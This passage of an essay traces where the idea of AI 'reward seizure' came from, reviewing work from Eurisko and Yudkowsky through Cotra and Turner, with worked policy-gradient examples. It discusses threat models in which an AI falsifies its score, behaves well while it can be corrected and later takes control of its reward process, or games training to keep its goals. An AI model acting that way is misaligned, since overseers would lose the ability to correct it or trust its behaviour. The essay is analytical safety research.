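Four tests help to trace where each writer got the idea. Dates can rule out sources published after the writer's own text, and citations show whom the writer credited. Shared wording can reveal an uncredited source. For example, Sutton and Barto write about policies and returns, while other people might write about pleasure or utility. The fourth test is scope. If a writer predicts reward seizure only for reinforcement learners, that suggests the idea came from reinforcement learning, while a prediction about every machine with a goal suggests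 another source. The scope test is biased toward the claim that reinforcement learning was the origin, though, because only a system with a reward can seize it. A writer who got the whole idea from experiments on rats might also apply it only to reinforcement learners.

### Rats, fiction and Eurisko

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported an experiment in which rats could press a lever to send a current through an electrode in their brains. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, deep in the front part of the brain, spent most of their time pressing the lever, and one pressed it about 7,500 times in twelve hours. When the experimenters cut the current, the rats soon stopped pressing. In some other parts of the brain, the current had little effect or the rats avoided it.

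The experiment showed that stimulating the brain can strengthen a habit without food, water or anything else the animal needs. The experimenters had installed the wire and put the lever within reach, and the rat learned what the lever did by pressing it, much as the office robot might learn about the button by resting its arm there. The experiment therefore didn't show a rat scheming to reach its own reward circuit. The starving rats in many retellings come from a later experiment. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a short daily session in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation, and some rats took so little food that they starved.

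Hibbard proposed that an agent should apply its goal to its model of the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he treats the rat's bar as an exact match for Ring and Orseau's delusion box, since both let a learner act to raise its own reward. He adds that the comparison between rats and machines can't be as precise for agents without a reward signal.

The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), a man starves to death in his apartment while a current runs into the pleasure centre of his brain, and Niven's later novels call such addicts wireheads. The addicts know what the wire does and choose it anyway, which makes them a better model for claim E than the rats. Because they are human, Niven didn't have to explain why they would want pleasure.

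The third source is Douglas Lenat's computer program Eurisko, which searched for new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. It gave each heuristic a score called Worth. In a 1983 article, Lenat described a heuristic, h59, that quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. He and his colleagues were excited and couldn't see what it was doing so well. They eventually found that h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture.

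This was reward tampering, because h59 falsified the record that determined its score. But h59 was only a rule, and nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it represented its score or wanted a higher one. Eurisko kept whatever scored well, and a rule credited with other rules' work scored very well. So a system can corrupt its own reward process even if D is false of everything inside it.

Lenat had trouble preventing this, because the heuristics could access all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Fifteen years later, Sutton and Barto made the same separation part of the definition of a reinforcement learning problem.

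### Yudkowsky's case against wireheading in 2001

Lenat's story reached the literature on AI risk early. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, quoted it at length and called a self-modifying system that ruins its own goals "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI" ("Friendly AI" was his term for AI that benefits people). Yudkowsky (2001) had already listed wireheading among its subjects when he announced a first version to an email list that April.

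He discussed it mainly to answer an objection he had often heard, that any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure because "that is the only rational thing to do". He thought the people who said this were generalizing from themselves. Pleasure and pain look like the ultimate goals behind everything humans do, so these people assumed every mind must have them and put them first.

A subtler version of the objection, very close to D, holds that whatever indicates success becomes the system's real goal. On this view, the office robot must care about the button press because the press indicates that it has done well. Yudkowsky called this "the wirehead fallacy" and gave three replies.

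- A machine can learn from its mistakes without anything like pain. Suppose an AI crossing a room gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It can work out that the distraction delayed it and deliberately give less priority to whatever caused the distraction. Its goal is still to cross the room.
- If the indicator of success replaced the goal, then something that indicates the state of the indicator should replace the indicator. A machine that wanted a high number on its pleasure counter should go on to want only the belief that the number is high, and it is hard to see where this would stop.
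- A machine that judges possible futures by its present goals would see a future with a jammed pleasure counter as a malfunction.

The second reply is weaker than it looks because AIXI's equation defines the reward input, and nothing further along, as the thing to maximize, which settles where the regress stops. The third reply works only if the machine's present goals are about the world. Yudkowsky could assume so in 2001 because he was imagining a machine whose programmers design its goals and explain to it what they are for, not a policy shaped by training on reward.

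He also thought Lenat's protected level would work only in the early stages of an AI's development. A more mature AI would sometimes have to change its goal system, so it should treat every such change as suspect and make only those whose consequences it could predict well enough.

*Creating Friendly AI* therefore fits the origin claim poorly. Yudkowsky denied D for the machines he wanted to build. If he reported his opponents fairly, they believed something like D because of human pleasure. He didn't name them, and he may have picked a version of their argument that was easy to answer. Still, the only scientific work he quoted on wireheading was Lenat's.

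He viewed AIXI differently. In a 2003 discussion on an AI mailing list, he argued that the computable version of AIXI would fail at some tasks that people can solve, such as those resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma. He defined success by reward alone to keep the argument separate from safety. But he also held that AIXI would kill its users and take control of its reward button. A LessWrong reader later wrote to Hutter about this and reported that Hutter didn't agree.

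Yudkowsky's two positions are compatible because a machine with goals about the world has a reason to protect them from a false signal, whereas AIXI's only goal is to maximize its reward signal.

### Hibbard's happiness signal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in a computer graphics journal, Hibbard (2001) proposed to make superintelligence safe by choosing its reward. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more capable machines as innate emotional values, and Hibbard called the intended emotion love. Human happiness would then reinforce whatever the more capable machines had been doing.

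In this design, reward is the machine's motive. Hibbard wanted D to be true and thought a good enough reward would make it harmless. He defended the approach in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) by calling reinforcement learning a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. He cited Eric Baum's book *What is Thought?* and an article by Legg and Hutter as other work that used the framework.

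Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this for years. In December 2002, in a message that Yudkowsky (2002) quoted and answered, Hibbard wrote that the key to human safety lay in controlling the values that reinforce a machine's learning. Yudkowsky wanted a design that would stay stable even if the machine could rewrite itself completely. Hibbard argued that Yudkowsky must be imagining a crude learner, one without a simulation of the world to work out which actions deserve credit for later rewards.

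The following May, in a passage that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky predicted that the happiness signal would fail because a machine could satisfy it with a drug he called "euphoride", or with quintillions of tiny mannequins that looked happy. The design would seem to work as long as the machine couldn't replace people, or expected to lose if it tried. Hibbard again answered that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions. But accurate prediction wouldn't prevent this failure, since a machine that valued only the signal would use its predictions to find the mannequins.

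Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces in a chapter for a book that Bostrom helped to edit. He asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces if engineers trained a network to recognize smiling people and wired a superintelligence to value what the network recognized. Making the pictures small would let the machine fit more of them into the same space. One square metre has room for a trillion faces a thousandth of a millimetre wide, which is more than a hundred times the number of people alive.

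Hibbard found the story contradictory because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a picture from a face. Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that nobody hands the AI code that it can give back if the code does the wrong thing: "The AI *is* the code." A superintelligence might understand that its designers had meant living people and still have no motive to care. The engineers couldn't train the mistake away in advance, because a young machine can't make trillions of faces, so they would never have the chance to correct it for doing so.

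Hibbard was right that a better classifier could reject this particular picture, but that doesn't answer the general point. He would have to anticipate every easily produced object or situation that satisfies the classifier. Yudkowsky repeated the criticism online in *Magical Categories*, where he also quoted Hibbard's complaint.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) considered the smiley faces "moot" but conceded a different error. He accepted that his machine would get more reinforcement by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. No improvement in recognition can prevent this, because the modified people really would be satisfied. He called it an example of "the general problem with RL" and credited two accounts of that problem, a page in Hutter's 2005 book and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey.

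So a supporter of reinforcement learning came to accept something close to E, and he credited theorists of ideal agents. Yudkowsky would have liked to use the same theory, but he wrote in the 2006 email that AIXI, though a mathematically clear example, would have taken too much space to explain. He also said that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*.

### Any machine or only reinforcement learners

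In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems "of any design", with almost any goal, would try to improve themselves, turn their goals into a utility function and protect that function. He predicted that a capable AI would work hard to avoid wireheading, because counterfeit utility does nothing for its real goals. He discussed the rats and Eurisko as warnings about what happens when a system fails to guard the part that measures success. His account of rational goals came from economics, especially von Neumann and Morgenstern.

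Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) has a much narrower scope and reaches the opposite result. Using agents of AIXI's type, he argued that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that such agents would often work against us because human goals are different. He proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and treats its observations as evidence about that function. The office robot, designed this way, might take a button press as evidence that binning trash is good, but it would learn nothing about its goals from a press by its own arm.

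Dewey made D a matter of definition, which is correct for AIXI but not for a policy that comes out of training.

Bostrom applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in general in *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the most widely read book on AI risk of its decade. He considered whether people could give an AI good values by rewarding it, and answered that a reinforcement learner learns which situations are worth reaching only as means to reward. Insofar as it has a final goal, he argued, that goal is always to maximize future reward. He therefore thought that any reinforcement learner would be likely to wirehead if it had a good enough model of the world to notice the possibility.

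Bostrom's "insofar as" allows for learners with no final goal, but not for learners with a final goal other than reward. His argument applies better to a learner that uses a table of estimated values than to one whose policy is made of routines. He also explained that a machine that had seized its reward would still be dangerous, because it could use resources of every kind to guard the reward against interruption.

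Not everybody concerned with AI risk agreed in those years. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who surveyed the literature in 2013, reported "the opinion of many that such machines will choose not to wirehead", but he thought the problem was unsolved for any sufficiently capable self-improving optimizer, whether or not it used reinforcement learning. Tomasik (2014), who writes essays on reducing suffering, suggested that many agents might avoid wireheading naturally, either because they were too dumb to find out how to do it or because they were smart enough to see that it conflicted with their current values. He called the argument speculative.

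Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is the clearest case of using rat experiments to make a prediction about reinforcement learning. Russell, who co-wrote the leading general textbook on AI, described animals pressing levers to stimulate their own brains and asked whether a program such as AlphaGo could do something similar. It can't, because it can get the reward for a win only by winning. Russell attributed this to an artificial separation between AlphaGo and the world, and to AlphaGo's limited intelligence. A far more intelligent version might work out that something outside the board was issuing its rewards, and try to influence it.

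Russell blamed standard reinforcement learning for treating the reward signal as the reward itself. He wanted machines to treat the signal as information about what people prefer. A machine built that way would gain nothing from seizing control of the signal, and would lose its source of information. Russell's remedy is similar to Dewey's, and like Dewey he assumed that an ordinary reinforcement learner aims at the signal.

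Russell's criticism is good evidence for a version of the claim that the reward hypothesis created the expectation of reward seizure. He worked in reinforcement learning, and he thought its own framework implied that a capable enough agent would seize its reward. Sutton and Barto had excluded agents that control their reward arbitrarily, but Russell hadn't misread them. He was asking what happens when an agent in the real world can gain that control.

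### Predictions about what training produces

K. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, rejected the shared assumption in the same year. In a section of his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he denied that reinforcement learning systems are equivalent to reward-seeking agents. He pointed out that in current practice the training system is usually distinct from the agent it produces. Rewards guide the training but need not be a source of value to the agent. He allowed that reward-seeking agents can sometimes serve as models of machines that maximize utility and modify themselves.

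Drexler published the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Within five years, the same small institute had produced both an influential statement of D and a direct denial of it, so D can't be called the view of "the AI risk community" as a whole.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, made a different kind of argument in July 2022. In her essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, a company trains a single model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks with rewards from human raters. Cotra assumed that the company was racing its competitors, that this kind of training was enough to produce very capable AI, and that nobody took safety measures much beyond those already in use.

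Cotra argued that the raters' mistakes would favour D, not that D is part of what reinforcement learning means. Suppose raters misjudge 3 tasks in every 100, for example by preferring a flattering report to an accurate one. A model that always tries to be honest and helpful gets full marks on 97, while a model that predicts what the raters will reward and does that gets full marks on all 100. Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, so it pushes Alex toward what she called "playing the training game".

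If Alex ends up wanting reward, it will behave well while people can still correct it. As it gains access to more of the economy, the surest way to keep its reward high is to take control of the reward process and stop anyone from taking it back. Cotra also considered an Alex that wants something else. It would still have learned to get high scores from people who misjudge it, and would have its own reasons to avoid correction. Her prediction of a takeover therefore doesn't depend on D, although reward seizure is its most vivid version.

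A model that predicts its raters might score 100 where another scores 97, but that advantage matters only if training finds such a model. A week after Ajeya Cotra published her argument, Alex Turner published an essay against inferring that training will find a model because it would score higher. Cotra's argument may be wrong, but pointing out that reward isn't by definition an agent's goal doesn't refute it.

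### Turner's charge against *AGI Ruin*

Turner has since explained why he wrote the essay. He recalls that in 2022 prominent thinkers were confidently predicting disaster from agents that optimize reward, and that they seemed to assume such agents would result from reinforcement learning by definition. His main example is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

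The sixteenth point on Yudkowsky's list contradicts the charge. According to the revised edition on MIRI's website, training hard on an exact loss function "doesn't thereby create an explicit internal representation of the loss function" that the AI then pursues in new situations. A loss function is a measure that training is meant to reduce, so it works like reward with the sign reversed. Like Ngo, Yudkowsky argued from evolution, pointing out that people don't pursue reproductive fitness as such and even invented contraception. He expected the same of AI, so he was in effect denying that training reliably makes D true. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already described this difference between what training optimizes and what the trained system optimizes.

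The reward button appears three points later, where Yudkowsky writes that nobody knows how to use losses, sensory inputs or rewards to make an AI's goals refer to particular things in the world. On paper, current methods could at best make it care about some function of its inputs and rewards. If a powerful enough intelligence optimized such a function, he argues, it would have a reason to kill everyone and control its reward button "forever after". He sets a similar condition in the preceding point, where he writes that an AI that strongly optimizes the reward signal will kill you, "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal".

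Together these points mean that training may fail to give the AI the goal that the reward expresses, leaving nobody able to say what it will pursue, or may succeed and produce an AI that wants the button. Reward seizure belongs to the second case, which Yudkowsky thought less likely. A writer who assumed D by definition would have had no reason to raise the first case.

Turner can still object to what the list counts as success. The supervisor in the office wanted a robot that cares about trash, not one that cares about presses. Yudkowsky allows that a trained system's goals could refer to things in the world, as human goals partly do, but he says this would happen "by accident". Turner thinks designers could learn to make it happen. They disagree about how well people can predict and control what training produces, and neither can settle that by definition.

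This point also shows how much Yudkowsky's view had changed since 2001. His reply to the wirehead fallacy had required a machine with goals about the world, and he had assumed that programmers would design one. By 2022 the leading systems were neural networks that engineers trained but didn't understand in detail, and he no longer thought anyone knew how to give a machine such goals. His view changed because people were building AI differently, not because of a new theory of what reward means.

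Turner's charge is much more accurate about Dewey and Bostrom, who treated maximizing reward as a reinforcement learner's fixed goal. It also fits the way many readers may have remembered *AGI Ruin*, because an AI that kills everyone to keep its reward button is easier to recall than the conditions attached to that scenario.

### Applying the four tests

The table sets the predictions side by side.

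| Writer | Machine | Prediction about reward | Reason given | Earlier work or evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | AI with designed goals | It would see wireheading as a malfunction | It judges the future by its present goals | Eurisko |
| Yudkowsky on AIXI, from 2003 | AIXI | It would seize its reward button | AIXI maximizes reward by definition | Hutter's theory |
| Hibbard, 2001 | Reinforcement learner rewarded by human happiness | It would love people | Reward is its innate motive | Human emotions |
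| Hibbard, 2012 | The same | It would modify people to get more reward | A general problem of reinforcement learning | Hutter and Dewey |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Advanced AI of any design | It would avoid wireheading | False utility doesn't serve its goals | Economics, rats, Eurisko |
| Dewey, 2011 | Ideal reinforcement learner | It would work against human goals | Its goal is reward by definition | Hutter's theory |
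| Bostrom, 2014 | Reinforcement learner with a good world model | Wireheading is likely | Its final goal stays fixed on reward | Work on ideal agents, including Dewey's |
| Russell, 2019 | Very capable standard reinforcement learner | It would try to control its reward | The framework treats the signal as the reward | Rats, AlphaGo |
| Drexler, 2019 | Agent trained by reinforcement learning | It need not seek reward | Reward only guides training | Current practice |
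| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Trained AI | It would seize reward if training made reward its goal | None: he doubts that training would do so | Human evolution |
| Cotra, 2022 | Model trained on human ratings | It would probably aim at reward and take control | Raters' mistakes favour reward-seeking | Training with human feedback |

The dates do little to rule out the textbook's influence, since every risk text in the table is later than the 1998 textbook and any of these writers could have read it. But the main ideas behind E were available before the textbook. By 1983, Olds and Milner had described an animal that stimulates its own brain, Niven a person who chooses to do so, and Lenat a program that corrupts its own score.

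When these writers explained where the idea of seizure came from, they cited the rats, Eurisko, or Hutter and the theorists who followed him, which supports the rival explanations. They may still have been influenced by Sutton and Barto, since people often don't cite a standard textbook when its ideas seem like common knowledge.

The early texts use different terms from the later ones. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote about pleasure, supergoals and indicators of success, terms that Sutton and Barto don't use. Dewey, Bostrom and Russell wrote about maximizing reward, as Sutton and Barto's textbook does. But Hutter was also using those words by then, and Bostrom described reward as a special kind of percept, which is closer to the stream of inputs in Hutter's AIXI than to anything in the textbook. The vocabulary shows that reinforcement learning in a broad sense had entered the debate by 2011, but not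 which book it came from.

The best support for the claim that the reward hypothesis created this expectation is that most of the confident predictions of reward seizure concern reinforcement learners, the one kind of machine that its own theorists described as maximizing reward. Dewey, Bostrom and Russell confined their predictions to reinforcement learners, while Omohundro, who wrote about every kind of advanced AI, predicted the reverse. Yampolskiy, however, worried about all self-improving optimizers, and Ring and Orseau had found that an agent with a goal about its own observations would deceive itself without any reward signal. Dewey used reward maximization as the exact definition of an ideal agent. Bostrom extended it to any reinforcement learner with a good enough model of the world, but gave no argument that training would produce an agent that maximizes reward.

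## Reward as a training signal

Bostrom left out the step from training an agent on reward to the agent wanting reward. That step depends on what a reward does to the agent's policy when it arrives. The gradient bandit, a method in the second chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 edition, is simple enough to check by hand.

### What a single reward changes

The gradient bandit chooses again and again among a few actions, with no states to keep track of. It gives each action a number called a preference, H, and turns the preferences into probabilities:

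π(a) = e^H(a) / Σ{b} e^H(b)

The sum runs over all available actions, so an action with a higher preference is chosen more often. Sutton and Barto write that the preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward". Adding 1,000 to every preference leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas doing the same to a table of predicted rewards would make every prediction wrong.

After the program takes an action A and receives a reward R, it updates the preferences:

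H(A) ← H(A) + α(R − B)(1 − π(A))

H(a) ← H(a) − α(R − B)π(a), for every other action a

Here α is the step size and B is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. A reward above the baseline makes the chosen action more likely and the others less likely, and a reward below it does the opposite.

Suppose the office robot can either bin an item or hold down the button. Its preference is 0 for binning and −4 for pressing, so it presses 1.80 percent of the time. The step size is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Binning earns 1 and pressing earns 10, the value worked out earlier for an uninterrupted stream of presses. The table shows what one update does in each case.

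| What the robot did | Preference for binning | Preference for pressing | Chance of pressing next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | −4 | 1.80% |
| Binned an item, reward 1 | 0.009 | −4.009 | 1.77% |
| Pressed the button, reward 10 | −4.91 | 0.91 | 99.7% |

Binning makes pressing the button slightly less likely, even though pressing would have produced ten times the reward. The rule uses only the reward the robot received, so the 10 it would have received for pressing has no effect until it presses. A single press is then enough to replace a well-established habit.

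Sutton and Barto prove that these updates follow, on average, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. In the office, that direction is toward pressing the button. The gap between the preferences has a 98.2 percent chance of moving 0.018 away from pressing and a 1.8 percent chance of moving 9.82 toward it, which averages to a move of about 0.16 toward pressing. So the algorithm pushes toward more reward when we average over everything the robot might do, but a robot that has only ever binned trash has moved away from pressing.

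In practice, the outcome depends on how likely the robot was to try the button at the start. With a starting preference of −4, it has about an even chance of pressing the button at least once within 55 steps, and about a 95 percent chance within 1,000. With a starting preference of −20, it would need about 485 million steps to have an even chance.

Like Eurisko's h59, the robot in the last row of the table appears to seize reward without wanting it. If somebody disconnects the button, pressing it brings a reward of 0, and with a baseline of 0 the update changes nothing. The robot therefore keeps pressing the button until its rare returns to the bin rebuild the other preference. A robot that wanted reward and knew about the disconnection would stop at once. With the average reward as the baseline, unrewarded presses would weaken the habit, but only gradually.

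The step size and the reward appear in the formula only multiplied together, so with the baseline at 0, a reward of 10 at a step size of 0.5 has the same effect as a reward of 1 at a step size of 5. For this reason, Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, has described reward as a multiplier on the learning rate.

Larger systems use the same kind of update. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, applies it to the weights of a neural network. PPO, a 2017 method that developers have used to train language models on human ratings, is a fairly small variation on REINFORCE. Both are policy gradient methods. Unlike the table, a network uses the same weights in many situations. Rewarding one action can therefore change what the network does in situations it has never encountered, and we can't learn how from the bandit example.

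### Turner's argument

Turner based his essay on this view. He argued that a trained agent won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and that reward isn't a measure of how good an outcome is. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't use a model of the environment to look ahead.

He starts from the idea that reward changes the agent. He replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" so that its pleasant associations don't influence the argument. When someone enjoys eating pizza with friends, the brain's learning process strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that it would be fun to see everyone.

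The next premise is that the thoughts reward strengthens are mostly about the task. A robot that is putting trash away is mostly processing trash, so reward strengthens its ways of recognizing trash, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the robot was having them and they helped to bring the reward about. Turner first claimed, as a general law, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that general claim and wrote that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He also allowed that learning could connect a prediction of reward to a motor routine and so create a new motive, but considered this only one of many ways an agent's values might develop.

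If the premise holds, later finding out what the button does doesn't give the robot a reason to press it. The robot can predict that pressing the button would make it press more often in future, but nothing in its training has made that outcome attractive.

Some theorems seem to contradict this, because they guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that they assume the agent tries every action. Under that assumption, if a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the algorithm would eventually make you travel there and take it. A real agent that explored this way would soon destroy itself, so engineers don't build agents that do, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the agents they build.

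Turner finally argues that a capable agent would protect the goals it already has. A robot that cares about trash can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor. It judges that future by its present goal, so it avoids the button. Yudkowsky made much the same reply to the wirehead fallacy in 2001, but he had in mind a machine whose programmers had designed its goals, while Turner applies the argument to goals that come out of training.

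This step only protects a robot that can foresee the effect before it reaches the button, so Turner advised keeping the button away from an AI until it can predict how pressing the button would affect it. In the bandit, a robot without foresight went from 1.8 percent to 99.7 percent in one update, which is why the advice matters. Pope added that even a robot with no interest in reward has a reason to take control of the button if it wants to keep its goals, because someone else could use the button to change them.

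Turner concluded that wireheading had never been a likely outcome for agents trained by reinforcement learning, unless someone could explain specifically how thoughts about getting reward would come to dominate an agent's decisions. He still expected intelligent agents to have a weaker, secondary interest in reward, as people do. In a footnote he guessed that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This is an awkward concession because his essay defines a reward optimizer by this kind of choice, although people can prefer the pleasure to the pizza and still care about many other things.

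The argument depends most on its premise about which thoughts are present during training. If the policy already contains thoughts about reward that help it earn reward, the same mechanism strengthens them.

### Whether training would find a policy that wants reward

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human preferences, gave the main objection in the essay's comments. He argued that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, the rule "choose the actions I expect to lead to reward" will tend to get more reward than the rule "try to complete the task", so he expects training to select the first rule over time. Cotra's argument about raters who misjudge a few tasks in a hundred has the same structure.

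Turner's essay had tried to answer selection arguments in advance. Like Yudkowsky, he argued from evolution that "training selects for X" isn't enough to show that the result aims at X. He also pointed out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

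That second reply requires reward and task to coincide exactly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. A variation on the bandit shows how much depends on it. Let the two actions now be two rules for behaving, one that tries to do the task and earns 0.97 on average, and one that aims at reward and earns 1. Start the reward-seeking rule at a preference of −4 and follow the average push, ignoring chance. The two rules become equally likely after about 2,100 steps. If both earn exactly the same, there is no push in either direction. And if the reward-seeking rule starts at −20, the same change takes about 16 billion steps. Christiano is right that a small, steady advantage is enough to bring a rule to dominance, but the time this takes depends enormously on whether the rule was there to begin with. (In a real network the two rules would share most of their machinery, so these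 figures show only the direction of the effect.)

Christiano also thought that humans are weak evidence for Turner's side. Much of what happens in a human brain isn't a search for policies with high reward, and this may explain why people want things other than reward. He mentioned fearing death and wanting one's children to succeed as examples that don't seem to fit a theory in which everything comes from reward.

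Steven Byrnes, who has written at length on the brain as a reinforcement learner, replied that an agent won't necessarily end up pursuing reward, but might. Reward and task usually go together in the first few examples an agent sees, so it might come to want the task, the reward or both, and he thought it hard to predict which. If it mostly wants the task, and becomes intelligent and self-aware before the two diverge, it may be able to keep its goal from changing.

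Byrnes noticed, though, that protecting a goal can require opposite behaviour depending on when the updates happen. A creature that wants as many raspberries as possible to be eaten should avoid addictive drugs if it learns continually from its own experience, because the drugs would make it stop caring about raspberries. If it is instead one of a population under natural selection, it should try to have as many descendants as it can, because they will inherit its taste for raspberries. Training that updates a policy at the end of each episode resembles the second case. A robot that loves trash and knows it is in such training has a reason to score as highly as possible, so that the update strengthens the policy it already has. Turner's conclusion that a trash-loving robot would avoid the button is therefore correct only for some training arrangements.

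Training on many kinds of task could also lead to reward-seeking, as Turner himself pointed out. If a model trains on mazes, sonnets and many other tasks, only mazes strengthen its maze routines, but every task could strengthen a habit of working out what will bring reward. With 1,000 kinds of task in equal shares, that habit could be strengthened up to 1,000 times as often as the maze routines. Turner answered that this training selects just as hard for actually doing the tasks, and that wanting reward is only one of the motives that would produce the same behaviour. He is right, but a network may learn one motive that covers 1,000 tasks more easily than 1,000 separate motives.

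Turner had asked for a detailed account of how a reward optimizer could arise, and said that he knew of none. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and a long-time participant in these discussions, offered one:

- The agent receives its reward as an explicit input, in addition to having the reward shape its policy.
- The agent has become curious, so it wonders what this number is and notices that the number depends on its own behaviour.
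- It has also learned to explore, and at some point considers whether it should try to raise the number on purpose.
- It might well decide against it. But a small change to the network that made it decide in favour would bring in more reward, so training pushes in that direction.

Dai claimed only that this was likely enough to deserve attention. The weakest part of his story is the assumption that the agent receives its reward as an explicit input, because a policy gradient can shape a network that never sees its reward. The last step also needs the agent to act on the idea at least occasionally, for the same reason that the bandit had to press the button once. Neither gap is hard to fill, since an agent could infer that rewards exist without seeing the numbers, and one that explores deliberately is more likely to test an idea than one that moves randomly. Dai also questioned Turner's standard.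 He had needed a conscious effort to think of the story, and he didn't see how anyone could find a mechanism for reward-seeking if they first had to stop considering the possibility.

Turner made the largest change to the argument. In 2022, he had argued that an agent wouldn't think about reward early in training. He compared reward to the colour of a wall. Nobody expects a robot that puts away trash in a blue room to become obsessed with blue walls, and he saw no reason to treat reward differently. In a 2025 note, he wrote that he hadn't understood at the time what the pretraining of language models would make possible. Before reinforcement learning begins, these models are trained to predict human text, which includes discussion of rewards, graders and tests, so thoughts about reward can be present from the first update. Turner now thinks that training on human ratings "may well reinforce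 such thoughts", and says that experiments will have to settle the question.

That note removes most of the support for his premise in the case that now matters most, pretrained models. Unlike a robot that starts from nothing, a pretrained model may begin with a preference for reward-seeking closer to −4 than to −20. His more general point still holds, because we can't infer the motive from the training method alone. But anyone who applies the 2022 essay to a modern language model needs a new reason to think other motives will come first.

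### Agents that look ahead

Some critics thought the essay focused on the wrong kind of system. Jacob Cannell objected by pointing to planning agents, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI research closely, made the same argument in the 2024 discussion of Turner's later essay. Gwern complained that people treat PPO as if it were the only reinforcement learning algorithm and put systems like AlphaZero in a footnote, as though no future AI would plan, reason or search.

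AlphaZero has a neural network that estimates how good a position is, and a tree search that looks ahead from the current position. Suppose the network rates a capture highly because captures have usually helped, but this one leads to a forced loss six moves later. A search that looks only three moves ahead would still choose the capture, while one that reaches the end of the game would find the loss and reject the move. Gwern concludes that the network is only a cache, a store of approximate answers that saves the search some work, and that a longer search corrects more of the network's errors. In his view, the whole system optimizes only the reward signal.

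His evidence is how such programs play. They give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, and they take large risks when they are behind. A program that had learned to pursue captures or a wide margin would do neither. These programs seem to aim only at winning, which is the only thing they are rewarded for.

Turner didn't accept the conclusion. He argued that a system that searches using estimates learned from a signal may be optimizing something that went along with the signal in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces "or something stranger". He would agree with Gwern if the system's choices came mostly from searching on the reward itself. In the 2022 essay, he had already suggested that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation is search done while it is running.

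They agree that with unlimited search, errors in the network stop mattering, and that with no search, the network determines everything. Gwern's evidence shows that AlphaZero's search is good enough to overcome the attraction of captured pieces, but games of Go still can't show whether a program pursues reward or victory, since the two coincide. In an office, where an agent could get reward without doing its task, what such an agent pursued would depend on whether its model of the world included the button and whether its search scored plans by predicted button presses.

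Gwern also argued that a simple algorithm can produce a system more sophisticated than itself, which weakens the restriction to model-free methods. Evolution works by trial and error without any model of the future, yet it produced animals that learn and people who plan. A policy gradient might likewise train a network that plans internally. We could then infer little from the name of the training algorithm about whether the network plans, and even if it did, we would still have to find out what its plans aim at.

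People are the planners we know best, and the evidence from them is mixed. Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, believes that people do optimize for reward but do it badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a perfectly enjoyable simulated life. Herd suggests that when they imagine entering it, the grief of the people they would leave behind is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasures they fail to picture. He expects capable AI systems that choose by predicted reward to pursue it more strictly than we do, because a more capable reasoner would add up the rewards properly. Lukas Gloor, who has written on the philosophy of life goals, replied that many very rational people choose against reward when it conflicts with what they care about most. He argued that even a careful hedonist has to give up pleasure now for a distant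 future self, so the planning part of the mind can work for something other than its own enjoyment. Herd's theory has the same defect as Sutton's reply about the lever-pressing animals, because almost any choice can count as maximizing reward if grief counts as a negative reward.

### What Turner said the field had taught

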